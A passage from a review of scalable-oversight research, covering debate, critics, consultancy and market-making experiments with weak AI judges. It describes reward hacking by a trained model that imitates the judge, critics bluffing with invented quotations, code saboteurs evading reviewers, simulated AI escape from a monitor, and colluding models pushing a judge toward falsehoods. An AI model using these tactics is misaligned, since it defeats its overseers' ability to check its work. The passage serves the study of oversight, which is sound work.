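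The quotations may explain part of this result. A skilled honest debater can find a passage that settles the question, while a dishonest one is limited to what the story contains. A dishonest debater has more freedom when arguing about physics or code.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four games between an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat it. They gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer, *G*, and another as an opponent, *H*, so that the overseer wins with probability

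1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

They then checked how the two ratings change with a model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They used these trends to calculate success rates for whole chains of overseers, where a chain succeeds only if every step in it does.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
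|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret killer | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer | The judge improves, but the debaters' results stay flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for sabotage in a program | The saboteur improves much faster than the reviewer | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | The monitor improves, but the escaping system mostly doesn't | 9.4% |

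Debate's 51.7% is only slightly above chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, so their much lower rates aren't directly comparable. As the gap grows, the rate for debate levels off near 50%.

The result for debaters is more informative. In the main version, models debated questions about common misconceptions for three rounds, and the judge's accuracy did not change as the debaters got stronger. Engels and colleagues consider this promising, because a good judge might remain accurate against very persuasive debaters. But if skill helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones, the judge should have become more accurate as both debaters improved.

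In Backdoor Code, stronger saboteurs won more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked as intended. Among backdoors that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection, which makes the trend less alarming than it looks.

All four games relied on prompts to make models deceptive, and the debates assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other. Engels and his co-authors also measured only single games, so the success rates for chains are extrapolations. In a real chain, a mistake at one link could make the next link more likely to fail.

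### A critic for a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a judge who can see the whole problem and answer. A proposer solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, there was no critic.

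The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few examples. Elasky and his co-authors scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and wrong ones. This weighting matters because judges tend to approve answers. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

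| Debater and judge | Task | Share solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

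With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which was still significant.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. For training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer correct answers, because approving a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat the mistake.

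Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, depending on the format. With a critic, it had done so in 16% to 31%.

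The team acknowledges that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), updated in June with results on mathematics, instead says that the judge must be above some threshold of capability for debate to help. This threshold can't simply be the ability to solve the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash solved few of its puzzles and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its programming problems, which were easier than the puzzles, and didn't benefit.

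The successful judges also scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have asked it directly instead of using a judge. Oversight needs a judge because the critic may be dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to lie, since they could agree with the proposer and were not trained to win.

Longer debates didn't help. When Elasky's team removed the rebuttals and kept only the critic's opening statement, the successful judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. The experiment supports the value of one independent critique but provides no evidence for the many rounds of recursion behind the PSPACE theorem.

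The results were worse in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where debaters had to defend assigned statements. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged without an assigned belief, its accuracy fell by six points after debate and eight points after consultancy. Hearing an opposing argument hardly protected this judge, even though debate had helped people in the same study.

### Consultants who can change their minds

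A judge who can't follow a dispute might do better if the experts settle it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* with 620 multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks. They kept only questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right.

In this protocol, each model reads the other's argument, looks for the *crux*, the specific point on which the disagreement depends, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The models continue until they agree, for up to five turns. In the debates, both models had to defend their original answers throughout. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B served as the weak judges.

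| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the better consultant | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge who picked at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better, and it did worse than two consultants who never responded to each other, so the exchange of arguments seems to have confused the judges. But none of the three methods beat the simplest policy of always following whichever consultant was right more often.

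Cooperation's advantage over debate was largest with the weakest judges. When the researchers added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and grouped the judges by how well they did alone, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest group but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. This comparison used only one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

A short calculation explains why the judge's ability matters. Let *q* be the probability that the judge picks the right side of an open disagreement, which is also the judge's accuracy in a debate. Suppose that cooperating consultants settle on the right answer with probability *t* and on the wrong one with probability *w*, and that the judge accepts whatever they agree on. The judge's accuracy is then

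*t* + (1 − *t* − *w*)*q*.

This is greater than *q* exactly when *t*/*w* > *q*/(1 − *q*). If the judge can only guess, cooperation is better when the consultants agree on the truth more often than on a falsehood. If the judge picks the right side 80% of the time, they would have to agree on the truth more than four times as often as on a falsehood.

The assumption that the judge accepts any agreement is realistic. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the consultants agreed. It therefore provided almost no defense against what Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", in which the consultants agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason in good faith, much like the cooperating debaters in the theory of how debaters learn. Two dishonest models could get this judge to approve any falsehood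 by agreeing on it.

Pressure to agree can also make a panel of judges less accurate. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, panels in which most members started with the correct general belief fell from 93% to 82% accuracy during the discussion. Increasing the panel's size from three to seven members made no significant difference under any rule they tried.

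### Training a model against a judge

A judge that labels a fixed set of answers well may still fail in training, where the model can learn to earn more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. This is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent it.

They trained a model of about the strength of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. In each debate:

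1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob, played by the same model, writes a short critique.
3. The judge decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share *r* of these votes in her favor, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.

In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a third version, where they rewarded correct answers directly.

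Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice didn't learn to do this, and the judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones stayed roughly constant for much longer.

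Her best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. This is an improvement of only two points, and the researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so can't stop training at the right moment.

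The critic also needed training. In preliminary experiments, training with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. Elasky's untrained critics had helped judges label finished answers, but a model in training can probably learn to get past a critic that never changes.

Debate also did well when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as with the usual instructions, presumably because solving the problem correctly was the easier way to win. The baseline also recovered, but its accuracy then fell again. The debate result supports the idea that honesty has an advantage in mathematics, but the test was mild, because a model that had learned a harmful goal in earlier training might not give it up as easily as an instruction.

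### What the critics learned

Some reward hacking remained, because Bob can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a limit on the length of his critiques, he made them longer and longer and soon won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. The Google DeepMind team thinks debate training with current models will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the players.

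Bob had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it. This kept the game balanced. At 150 words, he sometimes became more aggressive and used bold text, and he occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

A word limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake. In the ideal debate about 1,024 numbers, he only has to name the wrong step, because the judge can check a single addition unaided. In real mathematics, a weak judge may look at the faulty step and still not see what is wrong with it. A limit strict enough to prevent bluffing may also prevent the explanation that the judge needs.

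With a weaker judge, a model with its private reasoning turned off and its written response limited to fewer than 50 words, Bob mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply raised the judge's accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without a reply. But Alice's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations, so the better verdicts didn't come from a better style of argument.

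Two further experiments show that Bob was far from optimal play. His reward had stopped rising early in training, so the researchers trained him separately, using the correct answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately, but when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. In this setting, convincing the judge was much harder than classifying the solutions.

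Other teams have had similar trouble. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics and found that the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They had limited how long their model could reason because it could already solve most of the problems. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling several arguments and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic through self-play added little. The support for debate training therefore comes mostly from one study that used a proprietary model, dataset and training method.

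### Market making without a human

Researchers have tested market making much less. In *From Competition to Coordination* (November 2025), Brendan Gho and colleagues use one language model as both the forecaster and the adversary. The forecaster answers a yes-or-no question, gives its reasons and states a probability. The adversary then writes the argument it expects to change that probability the most, and the forecaster answers again. This repeats until the forecaster has made ten forecasts or its last three probabilities differ by no more than 0.2.

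The researchers tried this with 16 models on five datasets about facts, common sense and everyday ethics. The models' final answers were more accurate than their first answers in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, and less accurate in the other 22. The Qwen models improved most, by an average of 6 to 10 points depending on the dataset. The GPT models gained 2.7 points on questions about common misconceptions but lost one point on questions about justice. Medium-sized models tended to improve more than very small or very large ones.

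These gains say little about Hubinger's proposal, because the experiment leaves out most of it:

- **The human:** The forecaster predicts nobody's final opinion and just revises its own.
- **Training:** Nobody trained the models, so a large change between the first and last forecast counts as success. In Hubinger's scheme, it would mean that training wasn't finished.
- **A settled forecast:** The forecasts 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 meet the stopping rule, even though the answer has changed from no to yes.

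The comparison with the first answer also favors the market, because the model has up to nine chances to reconsider. Some of the gain might come from the extra thinking rather than from the adversary. Gho and his co-authors report that the market was up to 8 points more accurate than debate, but both roles in the market were played in good faith. They didn't test an adversary that uses deceptive arguments, which Hubinger's reward could encourage.

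### Known answers, familiar judges and short exchanges

Researchers need known answers to score an experiment, but a developer who has them can reward correct answers directly and doesn't need debate. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the version that did this was the most accurate of the three. Debate would be most useful for tasks such as research planning, where nobody can calculate the right answer. The team expects that persuasive nonsense could be harder to tell from sound reasoning in such tasks than in mathematics.

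Scoring by the final answer also means that the judge should accept a correct number even if Alice made a mistake in reaching it. So when Bob finds a real error, the judge still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong and may have to solve the whole problem. In the ideal debates, one false step is enough to reject a claim, which accounts for much of the reduction in the judge's work.

The judges also resemble the debaters more than a person would resemble a superhuman system. In each of Elasky's five pairs, both models came from the same developer, and the Google DeepMind judge was a smaller relative of the model it judged. Related models may share blind spots, so the experiments could miss errors that a different judge would notice. A judge may also follow a related model's explanations more easily than a person would, which would make debate seem more effective than it is. One comparison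 matches a likely future practice, in which developers use each generation of models to judge the next.

Most of the debaters in these experiments were only prompted to debate, not trained to, so the losses of dishonest debaters are little evidence of how a dishonest debater trained to win would do. Even the trained debaters were limited to one solution, one short critique and at most one reply.

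Such exchanges are too short to test for obfuscated arguments, the failure that worries theorists most. A single counterexample can often refute a faulty program or a wrong answer to a visual puzzle. To test for obfuscation, researchers would have to train debaters on questions with long arguments that no short counterexample can refute, and reward one debater for hiding mistakes that the other can't locate.
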